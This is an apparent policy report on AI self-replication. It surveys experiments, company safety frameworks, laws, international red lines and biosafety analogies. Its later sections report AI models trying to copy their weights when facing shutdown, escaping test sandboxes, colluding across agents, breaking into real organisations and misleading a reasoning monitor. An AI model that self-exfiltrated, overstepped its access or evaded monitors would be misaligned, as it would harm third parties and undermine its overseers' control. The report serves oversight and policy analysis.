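Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline claimed. He noted that the target machines needed no login, that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread. He concluded that there had been no hacking, self-replication or agency. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register.

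Kurtzer is right that there was no hacking. Zhou and Freeman said that the lack of a login made their result an upper bound on real-world success. Palisade and the Toronto team had already shown that AI agents could break into machines with known flaws, so it was reasonable to omit that step and concentrate on the others. But separate tests of different parts of the process are weaker evidence than a single test of the whole, and no published test has had a small model break into cheap devices and spread from them.

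The objection about self-replication is also strong. The simulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The worm left working models on the devices, but they were not copies of GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman warned that a real replicator of this type would have no central point that anyone could switch off, but their experiment did have one. Turning off that server would presumably have stopped the spread.

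Even if a small model could do GLM-5.2's job, running a thousand copies at 15 TV boxes each would take 15,000 boxes. The boxes in each group would also have to stay connected to one another, and owners switch televisions off. But many devices on the Internet are poorly secured, and some have more memory than the boxes in the test.

The remark about agency is accurate but matters less, because Zhou and Freeman were measuring ability, and a criminal could give a worm the same instruction. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took a more favourable view of the study and called it a reminder to watch for when models cross a threshold. That is probably its best use, since other researchers can repeat the task, which small models currently fail, as new models come out.

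### Whether a model would try without instructions

There is much less evidence about whether models are inclined to copy themselves without being told to. In its trends report, AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Since that depends on how hard people have looked, researchers have also put models in situations that might lead them to try.

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* mentions one such test, in which an older OpenAI model tried to copy itself to another drive after learning that it faced a shutdown. Apollo Research, a British organization that tests AI models for deception, ran the test in late 2024. The researchers told the model, o1, to pursue a goal very strongly, then let it learn from notes that another model would replace it. In about 2 per cent of trials, it tried to copy what it took to be its weights. The file was a stand-in,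 so no copy could have worked.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents with conflicting work had written self-copying programs that nobody had asked for. Writing a program that copies itself is easier than setting up a working copy of a large model, and it need not involve any interest in survival. An agent whose work keeps disappearing may write a program that restores itself because that is a convenient fix. Still, this case is more relevant to what models are inclined to do than the success rates from Fudan or Palisade, because the copying arose from the situation and not from an instruction.

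Even if a model rarely tries to copy itself, heavy use could lead to many attempts. If it tried in one of every million tasks, a company that ran ten million tasks a day would see about ten attempts a day, while a researcher who ran a thousand trials would most likely see none. Developers could learn more by searching records of ordinary use for such attempts than by running more small experiments.

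A model's inclination to copy itself affects only whether it might escape by accident. If a person deliberately sets a model to spread, the model just has to comply, as the two models tested at Fudan did every time.

### Opportunity outside the laboratory

The most capable models tend to have the least opportunity to copy themselves. Nolan reported that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, copying the weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 hours, and the copy would then need a data centre to run in. The developer would have a good chance of noticing. Copying a model with 26 billion parameters over the same connection would take about three and a half minutes, and no developer watches where an open-weight model runs.

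Palisade's results suggest a way around this trade-off. A large closed model could break into the first machine and install a small open-weight model, which would then keep copying itself without the large model's help. The outbreak would grow only if the small model's R was above 1, so the small model's ability matters most in the long run.

None of the experiments by Pan, Palisade or Anthropic measured how long a copy would last on a machine whose owner was trying to remove it. AISI's RepliBench included staying in place as one of its four areas, and the models tested in 2025 were poor at it. A later test could give defenders ordinary monitoring tools and record how many new copies each copy made before the defenders found it. This would estimate R under realistic conditions, which a success rate on undefended machines cannot do.

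That test would need better containment than the earlier ones. Futurism also reports that, by Anthropic's account, a preview version of Claude Mythos got out of a restricted computing environment during a test, gained access to the Internet and sent a message. Researchers who test models this capable cannot assume that an isolated network will stay isolated, so they would have to test whether the model can get past the barriers before giving it any weights to copy. To test only whether a model would try to copy itself, they can follow Apollo and use a dummy file, which the model could not run if it stole it.

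## Which company policies, laws and agreements cover AI self-replication?

In 2023 and 2024, three leading AI companies wrote policies under which a model's ability to copy itself could trigger stronger safeguards or stop its development. By late 2026, all three had demoted or dropped that threshold, even though models had become much better at copying themselves. Laws do little to replace these thresholds. European Union rules mention self-replication by name, but California's do not, and no country is known to specifically ban it.

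### Anthropic: from trigger to changelog

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on biosafety levels. An early ability to replicate autonomously was one of the triggers for level 3. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

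In October 2024, Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but those safeguards would not take effect automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and later concluded that the level of ability it had picked did not call for level 3 safeguards. That conclusion may well have been right, since installing a copy on a cooperative server is far easier than keeping it running on a hostile one. But the company could have set a higher replication threshold instead.

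Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no trigger or checkpoint for replication, and the word appears only in the changelog. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December, seven weeks after two of its researchers, Zhou and Freeman, warned that small models might soon copy themselves between household devices.

The closest remaining threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a catastrophe. A large model that copied itself out of Anthropic's servers might fit that description, but a small model spreading between televisions would not, because nobody relies on it or has given it access to anything sensitive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of eight pathways to sabotage,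 where self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. The report rates the overall risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Anthropic therefore still assesses one kind of replication, though its policy does not explicitly require it to.

Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it did in 2023. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its main competitors are containing the risk and it has not yet matched them. Otherwise it publishes its reasoning, and its chief executive and Responsible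 Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is good enough.

### OpenAI: from Critical to a research topic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the strictest rule of the three. A model reached Critical, the highest of four risk levels, if it "can profitably survive and replicate in the wild given minimal human instruction". OpenAI would not further develop a model that was still at that level after safeguards.

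OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" into a new group of research categories. For its tracked categories, such as cybersecurity, OpenAI tests each major model and must have safeguards ready before release. For research categories, it promises to study the threat and develop better tests. The only response the framework lists for replication is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI said its account of how replication could lead to severe harm was not yet mature enough for tracking.

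The new definition is also narrow. It covers a model that can keep itself running, copy itself, avoid being switched off, break the law and gather what it needs to grow, but only if the result is severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms together caused roughly $11 billion in damage, so a model that caused as much would still fall well below the financial threshold.

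The definition also excludes replication that relies on abilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by hacking, as in Palisade's tests, would come under cybersecurity, where safeguards are compulsory above a certain level. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but the cybersecurity thresholds measure how well a model can attack, not its reproduction number, R, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but spreads well could stay below them.

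Some experts praised the update for putting more emphasis on autonomous replication, according to Fortune (2025). Replication now has its own category, but it can no longer trigger a halt to development. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that a company will fail if it tries to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially against replication. The objection is stronger now that researchers have demonstrated most of the individual steps of replication. OpenAI could still reasonably reply that nobody has shown how the harm would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

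The framework is changing again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, reported that a forthcoming model, Astra, seemed to be reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity and that other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework, but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* still applied it and confirmed Astra's Critical rating.

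That case suggests what a Critical rating for replication might achieve. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some work, strengthened its safeguards and went on to prepare Astra for release. Such a pause gives a company valuable time to fix its defences, but it is much weaker than a ban.

### Google DeepMind and a Chinese framework

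The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set a "critical capability level" for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies on rented hardware. The second version, in February 2025, dropped that level, and the company does not appear to have explained why. The September 2025 version instead had a level for models whose reasoning and stealth might let them undermine human control.

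The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose cluster tests showed some agents making far too many copies, kept replication as a separate subject in the framework it published with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release when a model crosses a "yellow line", and for suspending development or release when it crosses a "red line". In the laboratory's first assessment, most models were below the yellow line for self-replication, some reasoning models were above it and none had reached the red line. The laboratory sets its own tests, and no outside body enforces the limits.

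The American companies have some reason to focus on what a copy could do, since a copy does no harm just by existing. But a company that considers replication only as a route to sabotage or hacking may never estimate R, which determines whether one escape stays small.

### What the laws require

| | Is replication named? | Who must assess it, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, in a recital to the AI Act and in the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, before release and afterwards | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
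| California (SB 53) | No, but "evading the control" of a developer or user is | Large developers, under their own published frameworks | $1 million per violation |
| China | Yes, in a nonbinding framework | Nobody has a specific duty | None specific to replication |
| United States, federal | Not since January 2025 | Nobody has a specific duty | None specific to replication |

The United States was the first of these to address self-replication. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test whether models could "make copies of themselves". President Biden's executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report any test results on "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal testing of new models has since been officially voluntary.

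The European Union adopted very similar wording in its AI Act. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, lists models "making copies of themselves" among possible systemic risks. The articles require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but do not list them all.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks, including loss of control, and it lists self-replication as one way that control could be lost. Companies must report the assessment to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model. They must also report a serious security breach, including a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning about it. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the Act, and Anthropic, Google and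 OpenAI have signed. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the European and Californian rules. The framework defines loss of control in almost the same words as the code, but its list of possible causes omits self-replication and includes self-improvement twice, which may be a drafting slip. The most serious of its three tiers includes a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", which nearly describes successful replication. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

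California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could happen if a model evades its developer's control, among other ways. A company can comply without ever testing for replication if it decides that replication would not lead to a catastrophe on that scale. The maximum fine is small compared with the EU limit, which would be €600 million for a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

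China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources and replicate itself. Its guidance for companies and regulators is not binding. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are binding, but they mainly cover content and apply only to services offered to the public.

The European and Californian laws also share a gap, because they identify powerful models by how much computation went into training them. A common estimate of this quantity, *C*, is

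*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 27 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. The small open-weight models that could spread most easily may therefore fall outside both laws, although the Commission can designate a model below its limit. When legislators chose these limits, it was reasonable to assume that the largest models were the most dangerous, but for replication a smaller model has the advantage of fitting on more machines.

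Ordinary criminal law still covers a person who deliberately sends a model into other people's computers. It fits an accident less well. The case against Morris depended on his intent to enter other people's machines, but if a model breaks out of a test by itself, perhaps nobody intended the break-in.

### Research before release

The Hugging Face break-in happened before any release, while OpenAI was internally testing models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, according to the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. This was a failure of containment, not replication, but a model that could copy itself would have had the same opportunity.

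Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The company has since made monitoring compulsory when its more capable models undergo reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release.

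The company policies in force leave much of this stage to the companies' discretion. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to models it plans to release and to major AI agents that its staff use. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so a model whose risk OpenAI underestimates would not be covered during development. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. The analysis is useful to outsiders, but the model may have been running for weeks by the time it is published.

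SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks. But the duty to report incidents is narrower. If a model escapes and injures nobody, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to defeat its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The state might therefore never receive a report about a model that installed itself on a stranger's server.

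The EU position is less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its main training run, and the code calls for signatories to assess risks throughout that cycle. A company that intends to sell a model should therefore assess it during development. If the company keeps the model for research, it has a stronger argument that the Act does not apply.

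### Red lines between countries

The best-known international limit on AI self-replication comes from a statement that scientists produced in Beijing in March 2024 as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Its first red line was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award.

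Governments came closest to adopting this idea two months later in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union recognized that AI could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, including by replicating without explicit human permission. They agreed to work on thresholds for such risks. China did not sign, and the declaration from the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, set no thresholds.

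In September 2025, more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits by the end of 2026. The organizers gave self-replication as an example of what could be limited but left the final list to governments. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not agreed on a list.

### What would count as crossing the line

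The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes three tests for a good red line. People should be able to define and measure the behaviour, the behaviour should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should apply everywhere. One of its examples is "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The group did not claim that every example passed all three tests, and this one does not clearly pass the first.

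The Beijing line limits what a system is *able* to do, the Forum's limits what it *does*, and OpenAI's research category depends on how much harm results. The same event can therefore fall on different sides:

| Event | Beijing statement | World Economic Forum | OpenAI's 2025 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself in a laboratory because researchers told it to | Probably crossed, since the model has shown the ability | Unclear, since people gave the instruction | Not met, as there is no severe harm |
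| A cloud agent starts extra copies within limits its owner set | Not crossed if the limits count as approval | Unclear | Not met |
| A large model breaks into a machine and installs a smaller, different model | Probably not crossed | Not crossed, as it is not a copy of the large model | Belongs under cybersecurity |
| A model rents a server and copies itself there unasked, harming nobody | Crossed | Crossed | Not met |

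The second event is ordinary cloud computing, so a ban on all autonomous copying would prohibit useful software. The third could start an outbreak, yet none of these replication rules clearly covers it. A better rule would prohibit developers and users from letting an AI system install a working model, whether a copy of itself or another model, on a machine without the owner's permission. This would permit the cloud agent and isolated tests but prohibit the break-in. A model could still get around the rule if it paid for a server, so the rule would also need to require a person's approval for renting one.

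At present, companies mostly judge for themselves whether their models have crossed a line. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject. The World Economic Forum group suggests licensing or certification before release, continuous monitoring, and automatic shutdown and penalties after a violation. A developer could shut down a model on its own servers, but not copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

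### Whether the line has already gone

The 2026 essay *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* argues that red lines have failed because people respond to each new AI ability by debating definitions while companies keep releasing models. It gives replication as an example, claiming that AI is already "so far over this line it's hard to see it".

The essay's main evidence on replication is weak. It quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on most automated tests of autonomy that the company could no longer rule out a higher risk level. But those tests concerned a model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic (2026) made the same distinction in February, judging that the model had not reached its AI research threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". A model can be excellent at programming and still be unable to keep a copy of itself running on a defended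 machine.

The replication tests support part of the essay's claim. Models crossed one threshold in 2024, the ability to install a copy on a cooperative machine, but no published test has shown a model crossing OpenAI's 2023 threshold of surviving profitably in the wild. The Beijing wording is closer to the first threshold, which makes it a poor trigger for regulation now because regulators would have to act against models already in wide use.

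Karl von Wendt, an early advocate of red lines whom the essay criticizes, replied that abandoning red lines because companies ignore them would be like abolishing criminal law because somebody committed murder. He uses "red line" to mean a rule about what people may do, such as how much computing power they may use or which safety tests they must run first. The essay's author agreed that enforced rules would be valuable but thought that each unenforced rule made the next easier to ignore.

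Von Wendt has the better argument about what to prohibit. A ban on unauthorized copying does not become obsolete when models improve, because it does not depend on how capable they are. The essay is more persuasive about enforcement. Governments could begin by requiring developers to report any unauthorized copy within days, including harmless copies and those made during research. That would take less international agreement than a ban, and regulators would at least find out when somebody had broken the rule.

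## Which biosafety and dual-use norms transfer to AI systems that can copy themselves?

Biosafety rules are an obvious model for AI systems that can copy themselves, because they deal with things that multiply. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists practices that AI researchers might borrow, including safety officers, training, outside audits and graded levels of precaution. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that the government should control advanced AI much as it controls dangerous pathogens and nuclear material.

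Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned that these practices may not be widely followed, or may not do more good than harm, even in the fields they come from. The accident record partly supports this warning, since nobody has the figures to show how much each biosafety level reduces risk. Each norm also depends on some fact about organisms, or the laboratories that grow them, that is not always true of AI systems.

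| Norm | What it relies on in biology | Does it transfer to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Graded safety levels | An organism's dangers are fairly stable and well known | With changes |
| Committee review | Researchers plan experiments in advance, at an institution that can refuse | With changes |
| Physical isolation | Microbes do not look for a way out | With changes |
| Built-in containment | The organism needs something it cannot find outside | Not to open-weight models, and only partly to closed ones |
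| Accident reporting | Staff can recognize an accident and know whom to tell | Yes |
| Review before publication | Turning a paper into an organism takes a laboratory | With changes |

### AI safety levels

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels. In the 2023 version, level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the large language models of the time. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some early ability to act autonomously. Anthropic left the higher levels undefined until models came closer to requiring them.

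Both scales let people settle the precautions before the work starts, but it is harder to assign a level to a model than to a microbe. Microbiologists have studied tuberculosis for more than a century and know how it spreads and whom it harms. A new model has no such history, so its developer must estimate its abilities from tests. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. That was a sensible precaution, but the level partly reflected the testers' uncertainty.

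A model's behaviour also depends heavily on how people run it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A biosafety level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. An AI level could similarly apply to a model together with its tools, instructions and network access, and expire when any of them changed.

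Under *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, federal agencies would publish hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal bases these levels on biosafety levels and the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds. Quantity is a poor guide to the hazard of a replicator, since one copy can become many. Biosafety levels fit better, but they correspond only loosely to the reproduction number, R, so an AI scale would need a separate measure of how well a system spreads.

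Another difference is that a thief can copy model weights and leave the originals in place. American laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens must keep an inventory, so a missing vial can reveal a theft, but an inventory would not reveal a copied file. The copy also works as well as the original, whereas a stolen culture needs careful handling and may die. Developers therefore have to watch who can read the file and how much data leaves their network.

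Biosafety norms are especially hard to apply to open-weight models. The known stocks of smallpox virus are in two laboratories, which the World Health Organization inspects, but a popular open-weight model may be on thousands of computers, and no inspector could find them all. A safety level can be binding on the developer until the weights are public, but it is only advisory after that.

### Who would review the work

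A biosafety committee can review an experiment because researchers plan it in advance and work for an institution that can refuse permission. Universities and AI companies meet both conditions, but few AI projects face a comparable review. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, consists of the company's own leaders and cannot refuse permission. It advises senior management, and a board committee oversees management's decisions on that advice.

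The American biology rules would also give officials little power over AI companies, because the rules work largely through federal research funding and most AI companies depend on investors and customers. Government contracts provide some leverage. But *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI quickly into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million, which is small compared with the billions that the largest developers earn elsewhere. Britain regulates work with modified microbes regardless of who funds it. That approach would transfer better, though it would require a new law.

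The British government has not gone that far with AI. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. But AISI wants to help the industry agree on best practice, not impose requirements. OpenAI went further that month and urged governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

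Approval would also need renewing more often than in biology, because a model changes throughout its training. During one training run at OpenAI, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their proper tools were not working, and were sometimes rewarded for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A committee that had approved the run at the start would not have known about this.

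Ethics boards for research on people are a better precedent here, because they can suspend a project they have already approved. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally each would be a safety case, an organized argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new complexity at each level of ability makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

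Even an imperfect safety case would give outside reviewers something specific to examine. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes stationing federal examiners inside companies while they build their most advanced models, with full access to the facilities and models. This is practical for a handful of large developers, but it could not cover everyone who downloads an open-weight model and gives it new tools.

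### When the barriers failed in 2026

Walls and air filters work well against microbes partly because microbes do not look for a way out, whereas an AI agent may if it cannot finish its task inside. AI companies had the equivalent of laboratory accidents in 2026, when agents got out of several test environments.

At OpenAI, agents overcame controls that the company had tested and believed to be sound. They were trying to cheat on a difficult security test that included many tasks none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that should have been working separately also found ways to help one another. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Biosafety has no real counterpart to a barrier failing because the contained systems shared what they had learned about it.

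Anthropic's failures were more like ordinary laboratory accidents. After OpenAI's disclosure, the company searched records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organizations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. They did have access, but neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had realized it. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made a similar mistake in 2014, when they sent out live anthrax they thought was dead. Checking the connections before the tests began would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

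Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. In Britain and the European Union, researchers who have permission to grow a modified organism in a laboratory need separate permission to release it outdoors. AI tests with live access should likewise need their own approval. Live access can make a test more realistic, but it creates risks for people who have not agreed to take part.

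OpenAI responded with several rounds of new controls. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It had redesigned its networks so that compromising a single part would not be enough to reach the internet. Yet it had to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

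By late October, OpenAI had built offline environments and set its strongest models to search them for weaknesses. The models found some, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now ran without live internet access and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

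Testing barriers with strong models is better than assuming the barriers work, but it shows only that they resist models of about that strength. Biologists retest their safety cabinets, usually every year, because equipment wears out. AI developers would have to retest their barriers before introducing each stronger model, even if nothing has worn out.

Stopping a system quickly also helps only if somebody notices the problem. In July, about nine days passed between the first signs of the intrusion into Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as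 a simulation. A monitor that also checks network traffic would be harder to mislead.

### Dependence on something the laboratory supplies

The largest AI models can run only in a data centre, roughly as some microbes can survive only with a nutrient supplied in a laboratory. But this dependence is a side effect of the models' size, and it will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

A developer can also encrypt the weights so that a stolen file is useless without the key. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) encrypted the research model's weights, shut the model down and restricted access to it. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but they normally have to be decrypted before the model can run, so someone who controls the running system may be able to get a usable copy.

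Neither safeguard helps with open-weight models, which anyone can run and alter. One advantage of exact copying is that a built-in dependence would not disappear through random mutation, as it can in bacteria. But people could still remove the dependence deliberately, as the mirror-life group feared they would with bacteria.

It would also be hard to prove that a dependence worked. Biologists could test NIH's limit for weakened hosts, one cell in 100 million, because a single flask of culture holds far more cells than that. If an AI system completes *n* independent test runs without a single failure, the failure rate is below about

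3/*n*

with 95 per cent confidence. A thousand clean runs would show only that the rate was below 0.3 per cent, and matching the NIH standard would take 300 million. Even then, the result would apply only to the conditions in the tests, and agents that share information would not be making independent attempts.

### Reporting accidents

AI developers are in some ways better placed than biologists to report accidents, because their systems can record everything an agent does, while a biologist cannot replay an experiment to see when a virus escaped. Anthropic searched old records and found break-ins that had happened months earlier. The first two affected organizations it contacted had not noticed anything.

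The records help only if people search them thoroughly. Anthropic's first search missed some runs that had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then screened about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July, began notifying the organizations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. In that account, it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behaviour. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. It also accepted that it had relied too much on what the models had written about their own beliefs. A reporting rule could allow for such revisions by requiring a brief notice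 within days and a fuller account later.

Early warnings spread more slowly within OpenAI. A team there saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not see the significance of what the agents were doing. The agents broke into Hugging Face about a week later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

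If a rule like NIH's 30-day limit had covered any breach of an AI test's isolation, an outside body would have heard about the late-May discovery before the break-in. The report might not have prevented the break-in, but the body could have asked whether the tests should continue. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

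None of these incidents is known to have involved a model copying itself. Anthropic said that Claude had not copied itself out in any of the first three. In its accounts, OpenAI reports no such copying by its own models but does not explicitly rule it out. Between 13 and 19 July the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the independent investigation did not cover what happened afterward. Platformer, citing the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the public evidence was consistent with agents having set up unauthorized copies or taken their own weights.

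Lack of evidence is a weak reason to suspect copying, particularly because a large model would need somewhere to run. But a reporting rule could prevent such uncertainty by requiring a developer to state whether any weights or working copies left its control, and how it checked.

It could also guarantee outside investigators enough time and access. Three researchers from the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks with METR, which may see records from outside the period of the incidents and hear confidential information from staff. METR can have more time only if both sides agree, whereas an investigator with legal powers would not need the company's consent.

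### Deciding what to publish

Review before publication matters more for AI than it did for the H5N1 papers, because a released program or model may work as soon as somebody downloads it. The review therefore has to cover programs and models as well as papers.

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish three information hazards, meaning ways in which the products of research can help people cause harm:

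- **Product hazard:** software that someone with little skill can use directly, such as the complete code for a worm.
- **Data hazard:** detailed material, such as designs or model weights, that a person with some technical ability can turn into something harmful.
- **Attention hazard:** the news that something is possible or useful, which may give people the idea of trying it.

The remedies can conflict. A team that publicizes a danger may encourage companies to fix it but also alert criminals to it. The Toronto researchers reduced the product hazard by withholding their worm's code, but could do little about the attention hazard.

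Researchers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The worm researchers used or planned delays, redactions and vetted access. A developer of model weights can also offer access through its own servers first and decide later whether to let people download the weights. Of these two steps, only allowing downloads is irreversible. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this one-way movement an "access ratchet".

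They also describe problems that make it hard to decide what to restrict, and some of these are worse for AI replication than for pathogens. Two pieces of research may be harmless separately and dangerous together. For example, agent software that copies a weak model unreliably today might work well with a better model next year, so reviewers have to judge it partly by models that do not exist yet. Progress can also come in steps so small that no single release looks like the one to stop. Biologists can ask whether an experiment would make a virus more transmissible, but the abilities that help a model copy itself, such as programming and managing servers, are ones that customers pay for, so a software company cannot easily leave them out.

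Some researchers or countries may also publish what others withhold, which would limit what publication review can achieve. Even so, a delay can give defenders time to prepare.

A narrow trigger for review would avoid some of these problems. Reviewers could concentrate on research intended to make a replicator spread better, hide from defenders or resist removal. This trigger would resemble the advisory board's list of seven kinds of result in biology. It would have covered Zha and Wang's search for worm text that survived rewording, but not most programming research. Open-weight models would need a separate test of their ability to replicate before release, because copies could not be recalled afterward.

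### How a committee might review a copying test

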